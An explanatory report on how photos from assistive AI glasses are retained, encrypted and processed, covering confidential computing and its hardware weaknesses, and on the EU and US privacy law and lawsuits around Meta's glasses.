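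In 2025 a court overrode OpenAI's deletion promises. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement in federal court in New York, and they wanted to know whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

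The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and developers on OpenAI's standard terms, so it also affected people using apps built on OpenAI's models. OpenAI said it kept the data separate from its other systems and gave access only to a small legal and security team. The duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but the logs already saved remained available for the lawsuit. In the illustration above, a 30-day log of 600 exchanges could have grown to about 3,300 over the four and a half months that this duty lasted. It is unclear how far the order covered the pictures users sent, but the answers alone would reveal a great deal about a blind user because they describe the pictures.

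Customers with zero data retention were exempt because OpenAI had no stored logs of theirs to preserve. This is the strongest real-world evidence that not storing data protects people better than promising to delete it later. OpenAI's current terms still allow longer storage where the law requires it, and Anthropic makes the same exception.

A company can also fail to delete data. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon of keeping transcripts of children's Alexa recordings after their parents asked for deletion. Amazon disputed the claims and paid $25 million to settle. Those transcripts closely resemble the text descriptions that Meta's image setting does not cover.

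When several firms handle one photo, each keeps its own copy and deletes it on its own schedule. Deleting a conversation in an app does not necessarily remove it from the model host's abuse log. Anthropic's terms don't cover data handled by outside tools, and they make the cloud provider responsible when an app maker buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Two apps using the same model could therefore store the wearer's photo for different lengths of time. If a small company closes, as Envision may, there could be nobody left to carry out a deletion request.

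Training is the hardest use of a photo to undo, because deleting the photo doesn't reverse the small changes it made to the model's parameters. The only certain remedy is to retrain the model without the photo, which no company is likely to do for one person. Meta promises to stop using a voice recording to improve its products once the wearer deletes it, but that doesn't change models already trained on it. The danger from training on a single photo is probably small, since models tend to reproduce material that appeared many times in their training data. A labeled copy left in a training dataset would be a greater worry, because a person could open it.

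### What an outsider can check

Wearers can check more about their voice recordings than about their pictures. The phone app for Meta's glasses has a log where wearers can play and delete recordings, and Engadget warns that people will probably be surprised by how many it holds. Meta also lets users download their transcripts. For live sessions, Sunglass Hut tells its staff that customers can review or delete the history in the app. When an entry disappears from one of these lists, the wearer knows only that the app no longer shows it.

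Someone with technical skill can confirm from the phone's network traffic that it sent a picture, and roughly when, but the traffic doesn't show when a server deletes the picture or whether a contractor received a copy.

Proving that a company stores data can be easier than proving that it doesn't. Anthropic's developer interface rejects requests to Claude Fable 5 from customers who haven't enabled 30-day storage. If an app maker discloses that it uses that model, a wearer can conclude that some company keeps their questions and pictures for about a month, unless Anthropic has granted an exception. A developer can also check the retention setting on its own OpenAI account, but its users can't.

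Comparing companies' policies, as Stangl and colleagues did for 13 companies, shows only what the companies promise. What they actually do has become known mostly through workers, lawsuits and regulators. In October 2026, US senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey asked Meta which images it uses for AI training and whether people captured by its glasses can have their data deleted (Cole, 2026, *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation*). They argued that keeping intimate images for AI development gives people more time to misuse them. They gave Meta until 25 November to reply (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*).

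A written reply would still be Meta's own account. An independent auditor with access to the servers could test that account, for example by sending marked pictures through the glasses with storage turned off and then searching for them in Meta's databases and its contractors' work queues. A large business customer might be able to negotiate such an inspection, but someone who bought the glasses in a shop lacks the bargaining power.

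## What does encryption protect, and from whom?

Outsiders can rarely check what a company deletes, so a wearer would be safer if the company could not read the pictures at all. This is hard to arrange because a vision-language model computes its answer from a picture's color values, and an ordinary model produces nonsense if those values are encrypted. Some computer therefore has to decrypt a photo of a pill bottle before the model can read the label, and the photo's privacy depends on who controls that computer.

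### On the network and on the disk

Apps normally send photos over TLS. When the phone connects, the server proves its identity with a certificate, and the two agree on a secret key that a listener can't work out. The owner of a café's Wi-Fi then sees only scrambled data, though its size and timing can still leak information. The server has the key and decrypts the photo as it arrives. If the app maker's server relays the photo to a separate model host, there are two TLS connections, and the photo is readable on the app maker's server between them.

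An eavesdropper could also store encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later with a quantum computer, a risk listed in Trail of Bits' security audit *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026). The risk is greater for information that may stay sensitive for years, such as a diagnosis, than for a photo of a restaurant menu.

Storage encryption scrambles files on the company's disks, which protects the photos if a thief takes a disk or the company throws one away without wiping it. But the company's software has the key and decrypts a photo for anyone logged in to an account that can open it, including an employee, a contractor grading answers, or an intruder with a stolen password. The website that exposed the AI toy's conversations with children showed readable transcripts to anyone who logged in, so storage encryption would not have prevented the exposure.

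Phrases like "your data is encrypted" usually refer to encryption in transit and at rest. *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (Izadi, 2026) lists encrypted data, face redaction and indicator lights among the protections on Google's glasses. Ordinary TLS and disk encryption would justify that description. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes protection against Google's own administrators as a separate feature that needs different hardware.

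Even basic encryption is uncommon in research on navigation aids. Zandi and colleagues found little security engineering in the studies they surveyed. One exception was a smart cane that encrypts its radio messages to phones and cloud services. This prevents people nearby from reading the messages, but the services can still read them.

### When one end is a server

"End-to-end encryption" usually means that only the people in a conversation can read it. In a WhatsApp chat, the ends are the users' phones, and Meta's servers pass along messages they can't decrypt. When someone asks an AI model a question, the server running the model is one of the ends. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* explains that this server needs the message in readable form to answer it, so without further engineering Meta would receive a copy. A company could call an ordinary TLS connection to its model "end-to-end encrypted"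 and be technically correct, but the wearer would get no added privacy.

Confidential computing tries to keep data on a server unreadable even to the server's owner. The model runs in a protected area of the server's hardware, called a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts that area's memory and blocks access by the rest of the machine, including the administrator's software. The wearer's phone needs proof that it has reached such an area, which it gets through attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software is running.

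Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that Meta updated in October 2026, describes the process in detail. Applied to a photo, it would work like this:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous token, which proves that the request comes from a genuine app without identifying the user. It sends the request through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Meta.
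2. Meta's gateway picks a server without knowing who is asking. The protected area on that server creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The private key never leaves it.
3. The server's AMD processor signs a report containing fingerprints of the software, a fingerprint of the public key, and a random number that the phone has just supplied.
4. The phone checks the signature against AMD's root key, which is built into the app. It also checks that the software's fingerprints appear in a log run by Cloudflare, an outside company, and that Meta has not withdrawn that software.
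5. If every check passes, the phone encrypts the photo and question so that only the protected area can decrypt them. If a check fails, it sends nothing.
6. The model answers inside the protected area, which encrypts the reply and keeps no copy of the photo.

The third step includes a random number so that a dishonest server can't replay an old report. It also includes the fingerprint of the public key so that the server can't show a genuine report from another machine, supply its own key, and then decrypt the photo.

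Because the server keeps nothing, follow-up questions work only if the phone stores the conversation. Meta also turns off caching between requests, which should prevent the timing attacks on shared caches.

### Who can inspect the software

Attestation proves which program is running but not that it is harmless. A program that copied every photo to a Meta database could pass all the checks if Meta had entered the program's fingerprint in the log. The guarantee therefore depends on whether outsiders can examine the program, and the three largest systems differ most on this point. They are Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, and Meta's Private Processing and Google's Private AI Compute, both introduced in 2025.

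| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Google Private AI Compute (November 2025) | Meta Private Processing (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect the software | Anyone can examine the published programs. Researchers in Apple's bounty program can also test live machines. | Auditors working with Google. The public gets fingerprints of the programs. | Researchers whom Meta considers eligible. Models and their standing instructions stay private. |
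| What leaves in logs | No personal data, even for debugging | Nothing by default, with exceptions set by policy. Usage statistics are anonymous. | Messages matching approved patterns, error reports with user data removed, and numerical counts |

A fingerprint lets someone confirm that two programs are identical, but it doesn't show what either of them does. When Google published *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), outside inspection of the system's attestation evidence was still only planned. The user's device checks the first server it reaches, and the servers behind it check one another against Google's internal records. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the design, so users at that stage relied mostly on Google and NCC Group.

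Attestation can strengthen a promise about storage, as Meta's handling of logs shows. Meta's engineers can't log in to the protected machines, so they need some log messages to find faults. A filter inside the protected area lets out only approved kinds of messages. The filter is part of the software that the hardware fingerprints, so if Meta loosened it to let users' questions through, the fingerprint would change and the new version would have to appear in Cloudflare's log. A researcher could then find the change, whereas ordinary deletion promises can't be checked this way.

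This protection still depends on someone checking the software. Trail of Bits reported that researchers could not rebuild Meta's software image and confirm that it matched the one in use. Meta may also withhold a program for around 90 days if it contains security fixes that a supplier has not yet announced. NCC Group reviewed Meta's message summaries mainly by reading source code within a fixed time, and cautioned in its *WhatsApp Message Summarization Report* (2025) that no such review could be exhaustive.

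Apple's system gives outsiders the most to inspect. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires that Apple's staff never have access to personal data, even during processing, and that none of it remain after the reply. The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over the system that sets up these servers, and Apple (2026) published the firm's report. The examination ended on 30 April 2026, before Apple began running some requests on Google's servers in June. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved, wherever it runs, but also that the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer.

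### Do any glasses use it?

Meta is the only maker of widely used glasses known to have announced such a system for them by December 2026. *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on 24 September that Meta was extending Private Processing to its glasses for transcription, searches that use the wearer's context, and long-term recall of earlier conversations or moments. The glasses check the server before sending any personal context. Meta stores the data the glasses need for later use only after encrypting it with a key that the user's device supplies.

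Ordinary questions about a photo are not on that list, and Meta's other terms suggest they still go to servers where Meta can read them. On the same day, Meta introduced an opt-out from image storage and human review, which makes sense only if Meta receives readable pictures. A blind wearer who asks the glasses to read a pill bottle should assume that confidential computing does not cover the photo, unless Meta states otherwise for that feature.

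Meta offers a confidential chat mode for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app, announced in May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*. A wearer could use it for a sensitive typed question, but it is separate from the assistant that responds to "Hey Meta".

Google first used its system in two Pixel phone features, Magic Cue and Recorder, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*. Izadi's summary of the protections on Google's glasses does not mention the system. Apple's glasses were only a reported plan in July 2026 (Velasco, 2026, *Apple Bets On Privacy To Make Its Smart Glasses Stand Out*). Be My Eyes, Aira and Envision do not describe a similar system in their privacy policies.

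A small app maker could rent a server with confidential versions of NVIDIA's chips from Microsoft or Google and run a freely available VLM on it, instead of building its own system. It could not use the best closed models unless their hosts offered the same protection. It also could not look at failed answers, except those from people who agree to share particular photos.

A wearer would also need to hear whether the protection was on. Meta displays a notice when WhatsApp uses Private Processing, and Pixel owners can find requests to Google's system in a network log in the phone's settings. Neither helps someone wearing glasses much unless software reads it aloud. If attestation fails, the safest response is for the app to explain the problem aloud and let the wearer choose what to do, because silently switching to an ordinary server would send the photo without the protection the wearer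 expected.

### What it costs in speed

Confidential computing slows AI models too little to explain why photo questions lack this protection. In 2024, researchers at Phala Network, which sells confidential computing services, compared language models on NVIDIA's H100 chip with the protection on and off. The protection reduced speed by less than 7% for typical questions, and by almost nothing for large models with long inputs. Most of the delay came from encrypting data as it moved between the main processor and the graphics chip. In 2025, a group at ETH Zurich reported a loss of 4% to 8% on graphics chips.

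A 7% slowdown would add 0.14 seconds to a two-second answer, which a wearer would hardly notice. The relay and the attestation checks also add some time when the phone connects, which these benchmarks did not measure. Models too large for one chip might slow down more, because the chips have to exchange data. Meta avoids that extra slowdown on its H100 servers by leaving the links between chips unencrypted. It considers the links difficult to intercept because they are very fast and nobody sells equipment to tap them.

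### Attacks on the hardware

In autumn 2025, three research teams showed that someone who can open the server can cheaply defeat the protection by placing a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Researchers | Cost of equipment | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham universities | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on older DDR4 memory |
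| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue University | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX on DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and the firm Synkhronix | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on current DDR5 memory |

Intel calls its protected areas SGX and TDX, and AMD calls its own SEV-SNP. WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the way these processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted output, so an attacker watching the memory lines can recognize repeated values and gradually work out secrets. Battering RAM gets past the startup checks by behaving normally while the machine starts, then redirects the processor to memory that the attacker controls.

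The most damaging result was that WireTap and TEE.fail extracted keys that Intel machines use to sign attestation reports. Anyone with such a key can sign a report that falsely shows an unprotected computer as protected. TEE.fail also used forged reports to make unprotected NVIDIA chips appear protected. A phone that accepted a report from any genuine Intel machine would then send its photo to an attacker who had such a key and could redirect the phone's traffic.

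Intel and AMD replied that these products don't promise to prevent physical attacks, and AMD said it planned no fix. That is awkward for services built on their chips, because under the industry definition of a trusted execution environment that Meta quotes in its white paper, the people kept out could include anyone with physical access to the hardware. An outsider is unlikely to get into a data center to carry out such an attack, but the model host's own technicians work there every day, and the system is supposed to exclude them too.

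Operators can make the attacks harder by having phones accept only particular machines. Trail of Bits found that Meta's attestation was not tied to Meta's own servers, so phones might have accepted a report from a suitable AMD machine elsewhere. Meta's October 2026 white paper lists authorized machines among the items Meta records for researchers, which appears to address the problem. Apple keeps a public-style ledger of the Google Cloud hardware it uses, which nobody can alter without detection. It also requires signatures from at least two independent suppliers for the most sensitive components, so a stolen Intel key alone should not fool an iPhone.

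Anonymous routing limits the damage in a different way, by preventing an insider from choosing whose photos reach a compromised machine. If the insider has tapped one server in 1,000 and the system assigns requests at random, each photo is as likely to be exposed as it would be if people reviewed one picture in 1,000. A wearer who sends ten photos a day would very probably use the tapped server within a year. The insider would see only a few anonymous photos, but one that showed an envelope with a name and address on it could identify the wearer.

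Some attacks don't require opening the machine. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a flaw in Meta's system. The attestation fingerprint did not cover the tables that tell an operating system what hardware is present, so the software managing the server could have added fake devices with access to the protected memory. The attestation report would still have looked valid. Meta fixed this by checking the tables during startup. In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, published StackWarp, an attack that let someone controlling the host tamper with protected areas on AMD processors. AMD issued updates for it.

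These attacks weaken the guarantee, but confidential computing still protects photos much better than an ordinary server, whose operator can read them without any attack. With confidential computing, the operator would have to sabotage the system deliberately, and several people might notice.

### Computing on data that stays encrypted

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the server's hardware. It lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted result, which only the phone can decrypt.

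A toy version shows the idea. The phone picks a secret number, 1,009, and wants to hide the values 3 and 5. It adds a random multiple of 1,009 to each:

- 3 + 7 × 1,009 = 7,066
- 5 + 4 × 1,009 = 4,041

The server receives only 7,066 and 4,041. Its model computes twice the first value plus four times the second, which gives 2 × 7,066 + 4 × 4,041 = 30,296. The phone divides that by 1,009 and keeps the remainder, 26, which matches the result for the original values, 2 × 3 + 4 × 5. Multiplying the two hidden values also works, since 7,066 × 4,041 = 28,553,706, which leaves a remainder of 15, the same as 3 × 5.

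An attacker who knew a few of the hidden values could work out 1,009, so real schemes also add small random errors. These errors grow with each calculation, especially multiplication, and the server has to reduce them before they make the answer wrong, which is slow. The encrypted numbers also get longer, as the eight-digit encrypted product of 3 and 5 suggests. A language model makes billions of such calculations for each word fragment, and some of its steps, such as comparing values, aren't simple sums or products and need approximations that take a lot of computation.

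The other approach, called multi-party computation, splits the secret into shares and sends them to servers run by different organizations. The phone could split 3 into 7 and −4, and 5 into −6 and 11. The first server gets 7 and −6 and computes 2 × 7 + 4 × (−6) = −10. The second gets −4 and 11 and computes 2 × (−4) + 4 × 11 = 36. The phone adds the two results and again gets 26. Neither server's shares reveal anything about the secret if the phone draws them at random from a large enough range. But the servers can recover the photo if they pool their shares. They also have to exchange messages whenever they multiply two secret values. Many of the faster systems assume that each server follows the procedure.

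| System | Method | Model | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA (2023) | Three servers | LLaMA-7B | About 5 minutes per word fragment |
| BumbleBee (2023) | Two parties, with some homomorphic encryption | LLaMA-7B | About 8 minutes per word fragment |
| Cachemir (2026) | Homomorphic encryption on graphics chips | Llama-3-8B | Under 100 seconds per word fragment |

A short spoken answer of 30 tokens (word fragments) would take up to 50 minutes at Cachemir's speed and two and a half hours at PUMA's. A system that takes 50 minutes would have to become 300 times as fast to answer within ten seconds. These times are for text models, and a photo would add the work of converting the picture and processing hundreds more tokens. Neither approach is close to fast enough to read a pill label to someone waiting to take the pill.

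Homomorphic encryption works for narrower tasks. Apple has used it since 2024 to identify landmarks in people's photo libraries. The phone finds a part of a photo that might show a landmark, turns it into a short list of numbers and encrypts the list. Apple's server compares the encrypted list with its landmark database, using little more than multiplication and addition, and the phone decrypts the scores and picks the best match. The request reveals which section of the database to search, so Apple hides the phone's internet address behind a relay and mixes in fake requests. A similar service could tell a blind traveler which monument is ahead or match a package against a product catalog, but it could not answer an open question about a kitchen table.

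### Sending the model's numbers instead of the picture

A phone could also use split inference, running the first part of a VLM to convert the picture into numbers and sending only those numbers to the cloud. The phone then doesn't have to run the whole model, and a person looking at the numbers would not recognize a pill bottle in them.

Software can, however. In 2016, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a second network to rebuild pictures from the numbers inside an image-recognition model. They recovered colors and rough outlines even from its last layers, where the model had already reduced the picture to a guess about what it showed. In 2019, He, Zhang and Lee studied models split between two parties and rebuilt the inputs without access to the first party's part, although the results were blurrier when the split came later in the model. Their test pictures were 32 pixels square or smaller,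 so the experiments do not show whether small print on a label could be recovered.

The host of a vision-language model (VLM) may not need to rebuild the picture. It runs the part of the model that turns the numbers from the phone into text, so it can ask that part any question. If the numbers contain enough detail for the wearer to learn the name on the label, the host can get the name the same way, along with whatever else the numbers preserve about the envelope and the relative across the table. Adding random noise to the numbers, or training the phone's part of the model to drop private details, can reduce what the host can learn. Like redaction, neither helps when the wearer asks about the private detail itself.

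Splitting the model between the phone and the cloud may not save data either. If each picture becomes 448 tokens of 4,096 numbers each, a common width for models with about eight billion parameters, the phone would send about 3.7 megabytes per picture at 16 bits per number. The one-megapixel photo this replaces takes about 250 kilobytes.

With any of these methods, the app on the phone has access to the original photo, and a badly written or malicious app could send a copy elsewhere. The table assumes this doesn't happen and shows who else could still read the image.

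| Method | Someone on the network | Thief who takes a server's disk | App maker's server | Model host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS only | No | Yes, if a company stored the image | Yes, if it relays the image | Yes |
| TLS and storage encryption | No | No, unless the thief also gets the key | Yes, if it relays the image | Yes |
| Confidential computing | No | No | No, if the phone checks the host's hardware itself | Only by tampering with the hardware or exploiting a flaw |
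| Homomorphic encryption | No | No | No | No |
| Computation split between organizations | No | No, unless the thief gets enough of the shares | Only if it pools shares with the others | Only if it pools shares with the others |
| Split inference over TLS | No | In part, if a company stored the numbers | In part, if it relays the numbers | In part, and usually whatever the wearer asked about |

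## What does the law require when the images leave?

Most photos from assistive wearables still reach a company that can read them, and how the company handles them depends partly on the law where the wearer lives. The EU has one general privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers nearly any information about an identifiable person. The United States has separate laws for particular industries and states, and many of them don't apply to a photo of a pill bottle.

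### Who answers for a photo in the EU

The GDPR assigns duties by role. A controller decides why and how to use personal data. It needs a legal basis, such as consent, and must tell people what it does with their data and answer requests to see or delete it. A processor handles data for a controller and only on its instructions, so it has fewer duties of its own.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. According to its *Statement on Smart glasses*, adopted on 13 October 2026, the wearer, the maker of the glasses and the provider of an app or AI service can each be a controller, alone or jointly. One example is a company that analyzes an image containing other people to answer the wearer's question. The table applies these rules to the parties that handle a wearer's photo.

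| Party | Likely role | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Wearer | No GDPR duties while the use is purely private | Using the glasses for work or posting the photo publicly makes the wearer a controller |
| Device maker | Controller for data it collects for its own purposes | A maker that never receives the data has no such role |
| App maker | Controller | It is a processor if it only carries out another organization's instructions |
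| Model host | Processor if it only answers questions for the app maker | Training its own models on the photo makes it a controller for the training |

Be My Eyes says its AI provider uses photos only to produce answers, which fits the role of a processor. Meta runs both the app and the model, so it is the controller when its assistant answers a question.

The EDPB also says that companies should not rely on wearers to meet the companies' own duties, such as informing the people in a picture. On that reasoning, Be My Eyes would still have its own duties to the people photographed, even though its terms make users vouch that anyone whose face they intentionally submit has consented. The statement isn't binding, but the regulators who issued it enforce the GDPR.

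### Where private use stops

The GDPR doesn't apply to a person's purely personal or household activities. The EDPB's examples of this household exemption include sharing a photo only with a relative or friend, and using the glasses for translation in a private context. Asking the glasses about a pill bottle at home should qualify too. The exemption covers only the wearer, so the companies that process the photo still have to comply.

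Outside the home, the exemption is much less certain, because the EU's Court of Justice interprets it narrowly. In 2014 the court refused it to František Ryneš, a Czech man whose home security camera also filmed a public footpath, even though he had installed it after attacks on his house.

Hamburg's data protection authority applied such rulings to Meta's glasses in a report on 10 September 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). It compared a commuter wearing the glasses on public transport to someone operating a body camera. Such a wearer would be a data controller and would need either the consent of identifiable strangers or a legitimate interest that outweighs the strangers' interests. The authority concluded that wearers generally may not record people beyond close family and friends, according to MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026).

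Consent is difficult to get because people have to know about the recording before it starts. Hamburg's investigators found the indicator light nearly invisible outdoors. On the second-generation glasses, the light stays off when the wearer asks Meta AI about the surroundings without explicitly taking a photo. A blind wearer's most common use may therefore give bystanders no visible warning.

The authority accepted that visually impaired wearers can have a legitimate interest in finding their way, identifying objects and taking part in social life. This interest can outweigh a bystander's, though this has to be assessed case by case. One reason the authority gave is that a cane, a guide dog's harness or an armband often shows that the wearer is visually impaired. Someone with low vision who uses none of these may need the glasses just as much but would have a weaker claim.

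The household exemption probably no longer applies when AI training is on. The authority says it does not, because the data then goes to a company for purposes unrelated to the wearer's private life. The wearer and Meta become joint controllers, and neither normally has a legal basis for using bystanders' data. Turning training off therefore improves the wearer's legal position as well as the bystanders' privacy.

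Lawyers disagree about how far the exemption extends. *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces*, by the German law firm Noerr, argues that the exemption permits purely private use of such devices. In May 2025, a Cologne appeals court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The Hamburg authority replies that those people had accounts, received notice, could object and had chosen to publish, none of which applies to someone who walks past a pair of smart glasses.

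EU lawmakers may strengthen Meta's position. On 21 October, EU governments agreed on GDPR changes that would explicitly recognize legitimate interest as a basis for AI training, according to *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026). They also dropped the European Commission's proposal for an unconditional right to object, so a company could sometimes continue using someone's data despite their objection. The European Parliament still has to agree. Even if it does, a company relying on legitimate interest would normally have to weigh that interest against those of the people in the pictures.

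### Medicines, faces and servers abroad

The GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, usually the person's explicit consent. The Court of Justice defines health data broadly, and ruled in 2024 that it includes customers' online orders for medicines that only pharmacies may sell, even if the medicines don't require a prescription. A photo of a prescription label with the patient's name on it almost certainly counts. The wearer can consent to the use of their own health data, but not on behalf of a relative whose label is also in the photo.

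The same prohibition covers biometric data used to identify someone. An ordinary photo of a face isn't covered until software measures the face to identify the person. The prohibition therefore applies when a model uses a woman's face to name her, but not when it only describes her as "a woman in a red coat" at the door. Hamburg's investigators found empty database tables for faces and groups of faces in Meta's app, but no active face recognition. According to the authority, if Meta turned on such a feature, both Meta and the wearer would face the stricter rules. Strangers could hardly give explicit consent before the software examined them, so the law is strictest about one of the features blind people would find most useful.

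EU law requires an additional safeguard when personal data is sent outside the EU. The EU can declare that a country protects data adequately, and a 2023 agreement covers American companies that certify their compliance with it. Otherwise, the sender usually signs standard contract clauses with the recipient and checks that the recipient's local law allows it to honor them. Giving staff abroad access to pictures stored in Europe also counts as a transfer.

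The EU began talks with Kenya about an adequacy decision in 2024. Without one, Meta would normally have needed data protection clauses in its contract with Sama to send EU wearers' pictures to Sama's annotators in Nairobi, though the footage the annotators described may have come from outside the EU. These clauses impose duties on the contractor, but its staff can still see the pictures they have to label.

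### The gaps in American law

The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers health care providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them, so a pharmacy has to protect its record of a prescription. If the customer photographs the label and sends the photo to a consumer app, HIPAA usually doesn't protect the photo, although it contains much of the same information. HIPAA could apply if a hospital hired the app maker to provide the service on its behalf.

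The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can pursue a company that breaks its privacy promises. It has a harder case against a company that openly discloses human review in its terms. State laws fill some of the remaining gaps:

- **Faces.** Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the company acted recklessly or deliberately. Photos themselves are exempt, so the law matters mainly for face recognition. Texas has a similar law, and Meta paid the state $1.4 billion in 2024 to settle claims about photo tagging on Facebook.
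- **Health.** Washington's My Health My Data Act covers many companies outside HIPAA and includes information about medicines. A company needs consent to collect such data beyond what it needs to provide the service a person asked for. Reading the label would be part of that service, but training a model on the photo probably would not.
- **Sound.** Federal law generally allows people to record conversations they take part in. California and about a dozen other states require everyone's consent, at least for private conversations. If the glasses pick up two relatives talking to each other, the wearer may not even count as a participant.
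- **Access and deletion.** California and about 20 other states let residents ask companies for their data or its deletion. Bystanders can rarely use this right because they don't know which company has their picture, and the company may have no way to match it to their name.

Brian Hall, a privacy lawyer, told Gioino that US privacy laws protect the people who wear the glasses but not the people they film. In February, the Electronic Privacy Information Center asked the FTC and state authorities to stop Meta from adding face recognition to its glasses (EPIC, 2026).

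### Cases and complaints in December 2026

No court has yet decided any of the main cases about these glasses. The table shows where they stood in early December.

| Action | What it seeks | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| US class action against Meta and Luxottica | To hold them liable for undisclosed human review and AI training | Filed on 4 March, amended on 31 August, in litigation |
| HateAid's criminal complaint in Germany | Prosecution of company managers | Filed in August with Frankfurt prosecutors |
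| German consumer federation's suit against Ray-Ban | To hold Ray-Ban responsible for not warning buyers | Filed on 24 November |
| Dutch groups' case in Amsterdam | A halt to sales, changes to existing glasses and no AI training on people in the Netherlands | Ruling expected by 24 December |
| US senators' letter to Meta | Information on safety testing, safeguards and training | Deadline for answers was 25 November |

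Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu started the American case after the Swedish newspapers' investigation. They allege that Meta advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while sending recordings to contractors. The complaint that Hong reported in September amends this suit to add people who never owned the glasses but were recorded by wearers. The plaintiffs argue that even a bystander who agrees to be recorded has not agreed to let Meta store the recording or let workers overseas watch it.

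Meta can argue that its terms disclosed human review to buyers. It can't use that argument against bystanders, who never accepted any terms, but they may struggle to prove that Meta holds a recording of them. Meta told Hong, "We disagree with these allegations and will fight them," and said that many other companies review AI data in the same way. Komando mentions more than 70 people who sued because workers saw their private photos and videos, but doesn't make clear whether they are part of this case.

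The German complaint is about the design of the glasses. German law bans devices that look like everyday objects and are intended for filming people unnoticed, and selling one can bring up to two years in prison, according to Notebookcheck's *Ray-Ban Meta glasses hit with a criminal complaint in Germany*. HateAid, a nonprofit that supports victims of digital abuse, argues that Ray-Ban Meta glasses fit that description. Its complaint names managers at Meta, Ray-Ban and Oakley and four retail chains. HateAid's *Big Brother is watching* (2026) notes that the presumption of innocence applies. The retailer MediaMarktSaturn said its suppliers must follow the law, and Meta did not immediately respond, according to Reuters' *Germany* (2026). Anyone can file such a complaint, and prosecutors decide whether to investigate.

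Much of the case depends on whether people notice the recording light. The Federal Network Agency, which could ban the glasses, considers the light noticeable and sees no basis for a ban at present, while Hamburg's authority disagrees (Nicolaus (2026), in *Debatte um Smart Glasses*). HateAid published a survey in which 61% of adults did not recognize the light as a recording signal. HateAid has an interest in that result, but Hamburg's own tests support it.

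The other proceedings in Europe are less advanced. Britain's ICO asked Meta about its compliance with UK data protection law, according to *ICO writes to Meta over 'concerning' AI smart glasses report*. Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have called for a common EU position on smart glasses, Soares reports.

In their letter of 29 October, Senators Wyden and Markey also wrote that Meta had identified risks to bystanders before launching its first glasses in 2021 and sold them anyway, according to *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (Yildirim, 2026). Individual senators can't force a company to answer.

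### When a ban takes away an aid

HateAid wants Germany to stop sales of the Ray-Ban Meta glasses, and its press release does not mention disabled wearers. In July, Meta donated 15,000 pairs for visually impaired adults in Ireland through a national disability services program. A sales ban in Germany or the Netherlands would remove from shops a product that blind people in another EU country receive as an aid.

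A German ban could also affect people who already own the glasses, because the law on disguised devices covers possession as well as sale. In 2017 the Federal Network Agency applied an earlier version of that law to Cayla, a talking doll with a hidden microphone, and told parents to destroy the doll. Nothing suggests that the agency plans to do this with glasses. It says they remain legal to own as long as they clearly signal recording.

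HateAid's other demand is that companies sell camera glasses only if people can easily recognize them, for example by a colored mark around the camera. This would conflict less with access, since marked glasses would describe a room just as well. Some blind people might still object, because one attraction of the current glasses is that they don't single out the wearer as disabled.

Local bans on smart glasses can harm blind wearers more than their limited scope suggests. In September, Hamburg's parliament called for a ban on smart glasses on public transport and in swimming pools. A bus stop is one of the places where a blind person most needs a camera, to read the number of an approaching bus. In November, the Dutch regulator advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for general use for now. That seems to leave room for assistive use, but the regulator also urged venues to ban the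 glasses.

The Americans with Disabilities Act settles part of this conflict. It requires a business open to the public to make reasonable changes to its rules when a disabled customer needs them, unless the change would fundamentally alter its service. A supermarket that bans camera glasses would probably have to consider an exception for a blind shopper. A gym could more easily refuse an exception for its changing room and offer a staff member's help instead. The Act also covers state courts, so a blind person could ask for an exception to the New York courts' ban on smart glasses, but the court might provide a reader instead.

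In the EU, employers must make reasonable accommodations for disabled workers, while the duties of shops and venues vary more by country. EU countries have joined the UN disability convention, which commits them to improving access to assistive technology and protecting disabled people's privacy. These commitments do not settle whether, for example, a swimming pool should admit a blind visitor's camera.

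Privacy advocates and officials often acknowledge the benefit to blind people but do not treat it as decisive. Markey, Wyden and Senator Jeff Merkley wrote in March that face recognition may offer "real benefits for blind and visually impaired users", but that Meta's record raised serious questions about its plans (Senator Markey's office (2026)). Henna Virkkunen, a European Commission vice-president, said that benefits for disabled people do not exempt the glasses from EU law.

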